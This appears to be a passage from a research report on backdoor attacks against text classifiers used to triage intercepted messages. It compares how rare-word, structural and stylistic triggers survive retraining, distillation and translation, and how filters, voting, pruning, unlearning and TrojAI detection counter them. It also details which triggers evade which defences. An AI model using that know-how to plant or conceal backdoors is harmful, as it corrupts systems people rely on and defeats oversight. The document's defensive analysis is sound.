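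The rare-word trigger scored 0.20 and the tuned trigger 0.60 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. After clean training on film reviews, the rare-word trigger's success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent, while the tuned trigger's stayed at 100. According to the formula, even a score of 0.20 should have strengthened the backdoor. The score is only a rough guide to survival because the formula describes one small training step, and Cui and colleagues measured alignment only at the model's last layer.

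A surveillance target who only writes messages has no access to the classifier and so cannot tune a trigger like this. The search requires clean examples of the task, many trials of alternative words, and the model's parameters, which are used to calculate both gradients. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker holds the model, poisons it and then releases it for others to use. The search also does not require the resulting words to make sense in a conversation. Such triggers are a greater concern for an agency that downloads a model from an unknown source than for one whose only untrusted input is intercepted text.

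Engineers often mix old examples into new training data so that a model doesn't forget earlier tasks, a technique called data replay. Cui and colleagues compared separate runs of the second round on the larger Qwen model, with and without old film reviews. The tuned trigger's success was 100 per cent with the reviews and 67 per cent without them, while accuracy on film reviews was 88 and 81 per cent. Replay had preserved both the backdoor and the skill it depended on, even though none of the replayed reviews contained the trigger. Freezing some parameters also kept success at 100 per cent, but accuracy on the programming task was only 10 per cent, compared with 46 per cent with replay.

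The rare-word trigger collapsed despite the replayed reviews. In triage, replay carries a simpler risk, because the old examples would come from the agency's own archive and might include some of the 1,200 poisoned messages. If the engineers added a random tenth of month 12 to each later update, the model would train on about 120 poisoned messages every time. Continued fine-tuning would then have the same weakness as retraining on the archive.

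### When the old classifier teaches the new one

An agency that replaces its classifier might also use the old one to train the new one. In this method, called knowledge distillation, the new model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that the old model (the teacher) assigns to each text. The student starts with its own parameters, so a backdoor can pass to it only through those probabilities.

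*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing backdoors that made language models answer harmful requests. The triggers worked 10 to 93 per cent of the time in these "teacher" models, but less than 6 per cent of the time in "student" models trained to imitate them on clean text. Most of the trigger words rarely appeared in that text, so the teachers' answers did not reveal the backdoor.

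They then built triggers from several words that were each common in the training text but rarely appeared together. These worked in up to about 60 per cent of tests on the students, compared with a usual baseline of about 10 per cent. Each word on its own had slightly shifted the teacher's probabilities, and the students learned from those shifts. Here too the attacker trained the teacher, and had to anticipate what kind of text the student would learn from.

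Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with images in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. A small artificial patch worked 99 per cent of the time in a teacher but 0.1 per cent in its student. They then chose a pattern that already occurred naturally in 3 to 5 per cent of the pictures and gave all of those pictures the target label. This backdoor still worked more than 96 per cent of the time in the student, because the student learned the teacher's response to the pattern from ordinary pictures.

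This need not contradict the earlier finding that common features make weak triggers, because the attacker in this experiment controlled the labels and could remove every counterexample from the teacher's training data. The student then copied the teacher's answers, so nobody corrected them. For an agency, the experiment is mainly a warning about letting one classifier label the training data for the next.

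The danger is greater if the trigger is still in use. The old classifier would then label new messages of interest as "routine" when they contain the trigger, and the new model would learn from those false labels. A backdoor could pass from version to version this way even after every original poisoned message had left the training set.

### Why the experiments disagree

After one round of clean fine-tuning, rare-word triggers in film reviews still worked 99.9 per cent of the time in the BERT model that Qi and colleagues tested, but only 4 per cent of the time in the Llama model that Cui and colleagues tested. The two backdoors produced different outputs. BERT's was "positive", which clean training continued to reward for about half the sentences. Llama's was a refusal, which was wrong for every clean film review, so clean training consistently penalised it.

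No experiment has tested this explanation, but it matters for triage because "routine" is the most common correct answer in the agency's data, which makes a triage backdoor more like the one in BERT. Defenders could therefore become overconfident if they rely on how quickly backdoors faded in the language models.

The clean data also matters. None of the later training data in these text experiments deliberately paired the trigger with a contrary label, so the models lost the trigger's link to its original label only as a side effect of learning other things. A high learning rate increased this side effect in both images and text, but the tuned triggers of Cui and colleagues largely avoided it.

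The most durable backdoors came from attackers with the most access, who could edit the model, choose its training method or write its instructions. Qi and colleagues did not need to alter the training method, but they poisoned 30 per cent of the data and used false labels. A surveillance target would have only a few correctly labelled messages and could not see the model. None of these studies measured how long a backdoor planted this way survives continued fine-tuning.

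There are also few benchmarks for the other two methods of retraining. With an archive or a rolling window, each new model trains afresh on whatever poisoned messages are in the current dataset, so the number of those messages matters more than any measure of how long a trigger survives updates. An agency could get some of the missing data by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of its classifier, running its normal updates on the copy, and testing it after each one.

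### Correction through use

A trigger helps the sender only when it appears in a message of interest. If an analyst finds that message and labels it "of interest", the message becomes a counterexample in the next training set, and retraining can then correct the classifier's response to the trigger.

That one message can have a large effect because its label contradicts the model's prediction. Suppose the model gives it a 3 per cent chance of being of interest. By the earlier arithmetic for logistic regression, it pushes the trigger's weight 97 times as strongly as a harmless message that the model already rates 99 per cent likely to be harmless.

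The effect also depends on how the agency retrains. If it continues fine-tuning the existing classifier, the update may contain the counterexample and no poisoned messages. If it retrains on the full archive, the counterexample has to offset all 1,200 poisoned messages. If it uses a rolling window, the counterexample would normally stay in the training data longer than the poisoned messages because it arrived later.

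No experiment shows how many corrections an agency would need. In the naive Bayes example, a single counterexample halved the trigger's likelihood ratio. In the test by You and colleagues described earlier, four counterexamples for every five poisoned texts almost eliminated a stylistic trigger on hate-speech posts but left it working half the time on film reviews. At that rate, 1,200 poisoned messages would require 960 counterexamples, far more than analysts are likely to find by chance.

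The first obstacle is finding the messages that the classifier wrongly discarded, because analysts seldom read discarded traffic. Suppose there are 20 such messages and analysts read a random sample of the discarded traffic. They have an 18 per cent chance of reading at least one of the 20 if they sample 1 per cent of the traffic, a 64 per cent chance if they sample 5 per cent, and an 88 per cent chance if they sample 10 per cent. They might also learn about a message from an informant or an arrest, perhaps months later.

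The correction then has to reach the training data. An analyst may add a rediscovered message to a case file but leave it labelled "routine" in the archive. The next full retraining would use it as another example linking the trigger to "routine", this time with a false label.

An agency could keep its corrections for longer by storing messages of interest permanently and applying the rolling window only to routine ones. The poisoned messages would then expire while the counterexamples remained. But old slang, places and names would eventually appear in the training data only under the label "of interest", and the classifier might start flagging people just for using outdated words. To prevent that, the agency would also have to keep a sample of old routine messages, preferably with no more than a few from any one group of correspondents.

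## Do translation, filtering and inspection remove a trigger?

Each of these steps removes some triggers and leaves others. Translation tends to destroy odd words but keep sentence structure, and one filter may catch a trigger that another misses. The stronger defences also make the classifier worse at its ordinary work, so it misses more messages of interest during triage.

### What translation changes

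The experiments closest to training on translated intercepts use back-translation, in which software translates a text into another language and then back again.

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues trained BERT on poisoned film-review sentences, then used Google's translation software to translate only the test sentences into Chinese and back into English. In a second test, they used the paraphrasing software SCPN to rewrite each test sentence with the plainest structure, a subject followed by a predicate. The table shows attack success rates.

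| Trigger | Untreated | Chinese and back | Plain structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 49.9% | 58.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 91.6% | 62.0% |

The structural trigger, an opening subordinate clause, probably survived translation because Chinese normally puts "when" and "if" clauses first. Rare strings may have survived half the time because translation software sometimes copies what it doesn't recognise.

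Translation reduced an unpoisoned BERT model's accuracy from 92 to 85 per cent, and the forced rewriting reduced it to 82 per cent. Qi and colleagues call both methods impractical for that reason. The errors these methods introduce also inflate the attack success rates that remain after treatment. In tests by Shen and colleagues, rewriting alone made an unpoisoned model misjudge a quarter of negative sentences, so the backdoor does not account for all of the 62 per cent.

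The classifier in these tests had trained on untranslated text. In one test, Gupta and Krishna translated both the training texts and the test texts into French and back, which is closer to a pipeline that translates everything. Their trigger was a meaningless string of letters in correctly labelled texts, and it worked almost every time without a defence. After translation it worked 36 per cent of the time on film reviews, 25 per cent on spam detection and 11 per cent on language inference.

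On the inference task, the backdoor was probably gone. The classifier was 83 per cent accurate, so ordinary mistakes could explain an 11 per cent success rate. Accuracy was 90 per cent on film reviews and 96 per cent on spam, too high for ordinary mistakes to explain the results there.

An agency would translate each message only once, which neither experiment tested. Translation might turn a blessing peculiar to one village into a stock English phrase. That would weaken it as a trigger, because the phrase would also appear in other people's messages, including some of interest to the agency. But a translator that always renders a dialect word in the same strange way could preserve a trigger or even create one. Neither experiment included a stylistic trigger.

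Some agencies may skip translation and train one multilingual model on the original text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack called TUBA, in which poisoned examples in one language gave GPT-4o a backdoor that worked in dozens of others. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) also found that triggers transferred between languages in tests on three models and three language families, and attributes this to the internal representations that the languages share. A phrase planted in one language might therefore hide messages in another, although neither work tested a triage classifier.

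The fine-tuning survey also covers attacks triggered by a particular language or a fixed order of languages within a text. Many people mix languages in private messages, so an agency with a multilingual classifier should check whether ordinary messages activate such triggers by accident.

### Removing duplicates

People often forward the same greetings and jokes, and an agency may delete duplicates simply to save work. Deleting them weakens a trigger if the sender repeats whole messages. If 150 of the 200 poisoned messages in the earlier naive Bayes example are copies of one greeting, keeping a single copy leaves 51 poisoned messages and lowers the phrase's likelihood ratio from 22.4 to about 5.9.

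Removing exact duplicates has no effect on a phrase that occurs in 200 different messages. No published experiment appears to have measured how this kind of cleaning affects a text backdoor. The nearest work, *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024), describes a defence that looks for triggers using the properties of the training data and what a language model memorises from it, instead of examining the model's weights.

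### Filters that look for odd words

A filter called ONION works much like the word-removal test that Yang and colleagues used. Before the classifier reads a message, ONION deletes any word whose removal makes the rest of the message more natural by more than a set threshold.

In the film-review test by Qi and colleagues, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100 to 40 per cent and of an inserted-sentence trigger to 81 per cent. The structural trigger still worked 98 per cent of the time because it contains no unusual words. Accuracy on clean text fell by one or two points.

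ONION performed much worse in Gupta and Krishna's tests. On film reviews, it cut the attack success rate to 31 per cent but also cut accuracy from 95 to 58 per cent, not far above guessing. They point out that earlier tests used triggers of several words, where deleting any one could stop the attack, but this can't fully explain the difference because Qi and colleagues also inserted a single word into film reviews. The threshold may matter more, as a low one makes the filter delete many harmless words. The filter would delete even more of them in informal private messages.

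People can look for poisoned training data by reading the oddest texts first, but this is slow. Gupta and Krishna used a language model to rank the roughly 60,000 sentences in their film-review training set by how unnatural they were. Only three of the top 100 were poisoned, and finding 80 per cent of the poison would have meant reading about 20,000 sentences, or about 56 hours at ten seconds each.

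### Filters that look inside the model

A neural classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and texts it treats alike get similar lists. The CUBE defence trains a model on the suspect data, groups the training texts by their representations and discards the outliers. Texts with the same trigger tend to form a small, tight group, so CUBE can find them even when the trigger is unknown. Engineers then train the classifier on the remaining texts.

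BadActs works on incoming messages instead of training data. It checks activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it processes a text, and pulls abnormal ones back towards the range typical of clean text. A third defence, MDP, hides parts of a message and measures how much the model's representation of the message changes, using a few trusted examples for comparison.

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* tested all three on film-review sentences with 5 per cent of the data poisoned. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

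| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | BadActs | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | 95.7 | 95.2 | 60.9 | 80.2 |
| Sentence structure | 80.6 | 22.0 | 40.5 | 38.6 |
| Whole biblical register | 99.6 | 6.0 | 42.7 | 78.3 |
| Old-fashioned word choice only | 99.7 | 43.5 | 79.5 | 87.1 |
| Whole tweet register | 95.9 | 0.0 | 59.4 | 37.0 |
| Informal language and slang only | 97.3 | 38.9 | 71.3 | 83.0 |
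| Short, choppy sentences | 99.8 | 32.0 | 44.6 | 68.5 |

CUBE eliminated the tweet-style trigger, but the subtler version still worked 39 per cent of the time, a difference You and Lowd attribute to subtlety. Rewritten reviews that resemble ordinary ones are probably harder to separate into their own group.

The inserted phrase passed through CUBE almost untouched, although human readers noticed it more easily than any other trigger. Counting would also find it easily. About 350 reviews contained the phrase and all had the same label, so its z-score, calculated as He and colleagues did, would be about 18, assuming no other review contained it. An agency that runs a sophisticated filter should therefore still count how often each phrase appears with each label.

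These results don't carry over reliably between datasets. You and Lowd found that CUBE's effectiveness varied widely from one to another, while BadActs barely worked on the blog posts and sometimes lowered clean accuracy by 9 points. ONION and three other defences did not mitigate their attacks.

### Voting among separately trained models

Engineers can also limit how much of the poison that gets through reaches any one model. They divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and have the models vote on every message. A poisoned training message can influence only the model trained on the part that contains it.

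Gupta and Krishna adapted this method, known as deep partition aggregation, from image classification. The next table compares it with their other defences against correctly labelled poisoned examples that were chosen to fool a surrogate model. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Defence | Film reviews | Language inference | Spam detection |
|---|---|---|---|
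| None | 95.3 / 100 | 84.3 / 100 | 99.4 / 99.9 |
| ONION | 57.9 / 31.2 | 59.1 / 19.7 | 66.4 / 23.1 |
| Back-translating test texts only | 87.1 / 41.6 | 81.3 / 22.3 | 95.1 / 28.4 |
| Back-translating training and test texts | 89.9 / 35.8 | 83.2 / 11.4 | 96.0 / 24.6 |
| Voting among 5, 2 and 5 models | 93.5 / 77.1 | 82.3 / 52.7 | 96.9 / 62.5 |
| Voting among 100, 20 and 100 models | 87.9 / 16.9 | 78.3 / 10.7 | 95.9 / 12.6 |
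| One model trained on the larger groups' votes | 88.1 / 13.3 | 79.6 / 10.4 | 96.2 / 11.3 |

With many models, little of the backdoor remained. A film-review classifier that is 88 per cent accurate gets about 12 per cent of texts wrong even without a trigger, so a success rate of 13 per cent is close to its ordinary error rate.

The method works largely because each model is trained on fewer poisoned texts. The simplest clean-label attack on film reviews used about 3,000, so splitting the data into 100 parts would leave about 30 in each. Poisoned texts would make up hardly any less of each part than of the full data, but the attack's success rate fell to 17 per cent. With ten parts, each containing about 300 poisoned texts, the attack still succeeded 88 per cent of the time.

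Triage would make this trade-off harder. If an agency with 1,000 labelled messages of interest divided its data into 100 parts, each model would train on about ten of them. With ten parts, each model would get about 100, but also more poisoned data.

An agency might do better to divide the data by groups of correspondents than at random. If every message from one circle of contacts went into the same part, that circle could influence only one vote, even with five models. None of these experiments tested this approach, and it would fail if the agency did not know which senders were connected.

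The extra computation is a smaller obstacle. Gupta and Krishna took 1.5 hours to train one film-review classifier and 13.2 hours to train 20 whose votes are combined. Every model in the group also has to process each incoming message, unless engineers train a single model to reproduce the group's votes, as in the last row of the table.

### Screening messages with word substitution

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect messages that a backdoored classifier would misclassify. The method leaves the backdoor in the model.

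The software replaces the words that carry a message's meaning with words that the classifier associates with a different label. It keeps punctuation, rare words and grammatical words such as "when" and "the", because a trigger is likely to be among them. An ordinary message should then get a new label. If the label stays the same with more than 90 per cent confidence in more than eight out of ten tries, the software flags the message.

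In tests on BERT, this detector caught 88 to 99.7 per cent of texts with structural triggers, depending on the template and dataset, and practically all texts with inserted words or sentences. Back-translation into French, tested as an alternative detector, caught fewer than 3 per cent of texts with the subordinate-clause trigger.

Stylistic triggers were harder to catch. The method caught 47 per cent of them in film reviews, 78 per cent in news reports and 87 per cent in encyclopaedia entries. The figure for film reviews is low partly because the attack was weak there, working only 66 per cent of the time. The method caught only 14 per cent of the film reviews altered by *BITE*, which spreads its trigger over many ordinary words.

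Li and colleagues poisoned 10 to 20 per cent of the training data, far more than a surveillance target could, and a weaker backdoor might not fix the label as reliably. Half of their test texts were also poisoned, which hides the problem of false alarms. Their figures for the subordinate-clause trigger imply that the software wrongly flagged about 13 per cent of clean film reviews and 2.5 per cent of clean news reports. Even the lower rate would produce 25,000 false alarms a day in a stream of a million daily messages.

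The method is more useful as an occasional investigation. Li and colleagues parsed the flagged sentences and looked for the most common structure, which identified the trigger in every test. They needed software that recognises parts of speech and a random sample of clean training text to work out which words are rare. An agency would need equivalent tools for its own languages and dialects.

### Repairing the model after training

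Pruning removes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* assumes that a developer has downloaded a poisoned BERT model, has clean data, and does not know the trigger. Its most successful method against structural triggers ranks the attention heads by how much they matter on clean text, removes the least important until accuracy falls to 85 per cent, then fine-tunes what is left.

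A backdoor with a structural trigger still worked 41.7 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, and 31.7 per cent after both fine-tuning and pruning. With a stylistic trigger, the best pruning method reduced the backdoor's success rate from 35.4 to 28.1 per cent. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

Pruning added very little to fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, which on its own left the structural trigger working 33.4 per cent of the time and the stylistic one 28.2 per cent. All of these methods also used about 60,000 clean, labelled sentences. An agency that had 60,000 messages it trusted could train a new classifier on them instead.

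Unlearning tries to erase the link between the trigger and the label directly. One method reverses ordinary training on the poisoned examples, which makes the model less likely to give them the target label. This raises the probability of the other labels, so the model may attach the trigger to one of those instead. In a triage system with two labels, the classifier would then associate the trigger with "of interest" and flag innocent people who used the phrase.

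Chapagain and colleagues designed their contrastive unlearning method to avoid this. They add the trigger to clean texts and train the model to treat each pair, with and without the trigger, in the same way. The training minimises

classification loss + 1.0 × prediction gap + 0.1 × representation gap + 0.05 × drift

The prediction gap measures how much the trigger changes the label probabilities, and the representation gap measures how much it changes the model's internal representation. Drift is the distance between the repaired model's parameters and the original ones, and including it as a term discourages unnecessary changes to the model.

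The tests covered five models, three datasets and three triggers. They measured how much each repaired model's accuracy on texts with the trigger differed from that of a new model trained only on clean data. The proposed repair method came closer to the clean model than the best competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations. For a structural trigger in LLaMA-2 on film reviews, the gap was 0.4 points, compared with 12.1 for the competing method.

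Some repairs failed. On news reports with a structural trigger, the repaired Mistral model was 47 per cent accurate, while the clean model was 79 per cent accurate. Other repairs worked better than their error rates suggest. The repaired BERT model still classified 48 per cent of hateful posts with the trigger structure as harmless, but its overall accuracy on posts with that structure was 74.7 per cent, almost the same as the clean model's 74.8 per cent. Rewriting the posts into that structure, rather than the backdoor, therefore probably caused most of those errors.

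The method also requires knowing the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues used CUBE to find it, but did not measure how accurately CUBE found the poison in their tests. Their poisoned texts all had false labels. When You and Lowd tested CUBE on poisoned texts with correct labels, the inserted phrase remained almost fully effective, so the repair might never start for some of the triggers available to a surveillance target.

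An agency that has found the poisoned messages has less need of a repair method, because it can delete or correct them and retrain the model from scratch. This takes a few hours for a classifier the size of BERT. Unlearning is more attractive for a model that is expensive to retrain, such as a large language model.

### What the TrojAI programme adds

The filters above check texts. An agency might also want to check whether a finished classifier contains a backdoor. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, aimed to produce software that could detect a backdoored model, also called a "Trojan", before anybody used it.

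Resilience Media (2026) reports that IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and that its researchers built large sets of clean and backdoored models for outside teams to tell apart. In a round that summarised the work on text, teams received 210 models to develop their detectors on, and the organisers tested the detectors on hundreds more (NIST, *nlp-summary-jan2022*). The models classified sentiment, picked out names or found answers in a passage. Half of the models in the final test set contained a backdoor (NIST, *Round 9 Holdout Dataset*).

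*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods as foundations for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis searches the model's parameters for signs of a backdoor and doesn't need any text. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to search for an input that forces a particular label. The report also describes problems that the TrojAI programme left unsolved.

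Applying either to a triage classifier would take extra work. A detector that learns from examples needs many models of the same kind, some clean and some poisoned, but an agency has only a few versions of its own. Engineers could train the rest on copies of the data with harmless test triggers.

A detector's alarms would also be less reliable in practice than in a competition, because backdoored models would be rarer. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. Nine in ten of its alarms are correct if half of all models are backdoored, but only about one in 12 is correct if one model in 100 is backdoored.

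Trigger inversion has an advantage here because it gives engineers a suspected trigger to test. It might find an accidental trigger instead of a planted one, but an agency would want to know about either, since both can hide messages.

### When a defence costs more than the backdoor

In triage, the main drawback of a defence is that it makes the classifier miss more messages of interest. If a defence lowers the classifier's catch rate by 5 percentage points, 50 more of every 1,000 messages of interest go unread. If 20 of those 1,000 contain the trigger and the backdoor works 92 per cent of the time, the backdoor hides about 18. Unless those 18 matter far more than the others, the agency would be better off leaving the defence off until it had reason to suspect poisoning.

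Defences that clean the training data avoid some of this drawback, but they depend on the poisoned messages being a small and unusual minority. They may not be in a new collection for a rare dialect, where one village could write a third of the messages. The filter would then treat that village's habits as normal. Voting can also fail this way if more than half of the parts contain enough poison.

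The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because most small, unusual groups in intercepted traffic are innocent. They may be speakers of a minority dialect, members of a religious community or people in one trade. A filter that discards outliers could delete their routine messages from the training set, and the classifier might then flag them because it was not trained on their ordinary conversation. Messages of interest are also a minority, so a filter could discard the rarest and most valuable kinds. Someone who knows the material should therefore look at each group before the filter deletes it.

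### Plain measures

Several useful precautions need no new algorithm. One is to record each training message's sender, channel and date, and the person or model that labelled it. Qi and colleagues suggest that a trusted organisation should publish datasets with digital signatures. A signature proves that nobody has altered a text since it was signed, which helps with data from outside suppliers. It doesn't help with intercepts, because the sender put the trigger in the original message.

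Records of authorship let engineers check whether a phrase linked to "routine" comes from thousands of strangers or from six people who know each other. They can then train a comparison model without those six people's messages and see what changes. They can also limit how many messages any one group contributes. If one group wrote all 200 poisoned messages in the naive Bayes example, a limit of 20 would reduce the phrase's likelihood ratio from 22.4 to about 2.4.

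The limit only works if the agency can tell which senders belong together, and a person with ten phones may look like ten senders. The records are also sensitive because they connect private messages to named people. Engineers could replace each name with a code, which would still let them count and group messages and would keep the sender's identity from influencing the labels.

The second measure is to remove a suspicious phrase and see whether the label changes. Engineers should run this test on all discarded traffic that contains the phrase. Testing only harmless messages would reveal little, because they should stay "routine" with or without it. If removing the phrase changes a message's label to "of interest", an analyst should read the message, since a backdoor would hide this kind of message.

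They can also add the suspected phrase to messages known to be of interest and count how many the classifier then labels "routine". Both tests need a control, because any change to a message can alter its label. If adding the suspected phrase changes 70 of 100 messages to "routine", and adding an unrelated phrase of similar length changes three, the suspected phrase is a working trigger. If each phrase changes 15, the classifier is merely unstable.

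Nobody can delete a sentence structure or a style in the same way, so testing for those takes human writers, as in the dialect test described earlier. Because this is slow, it makes sense only for patterns the authorship records have already linked to a small group of senders.
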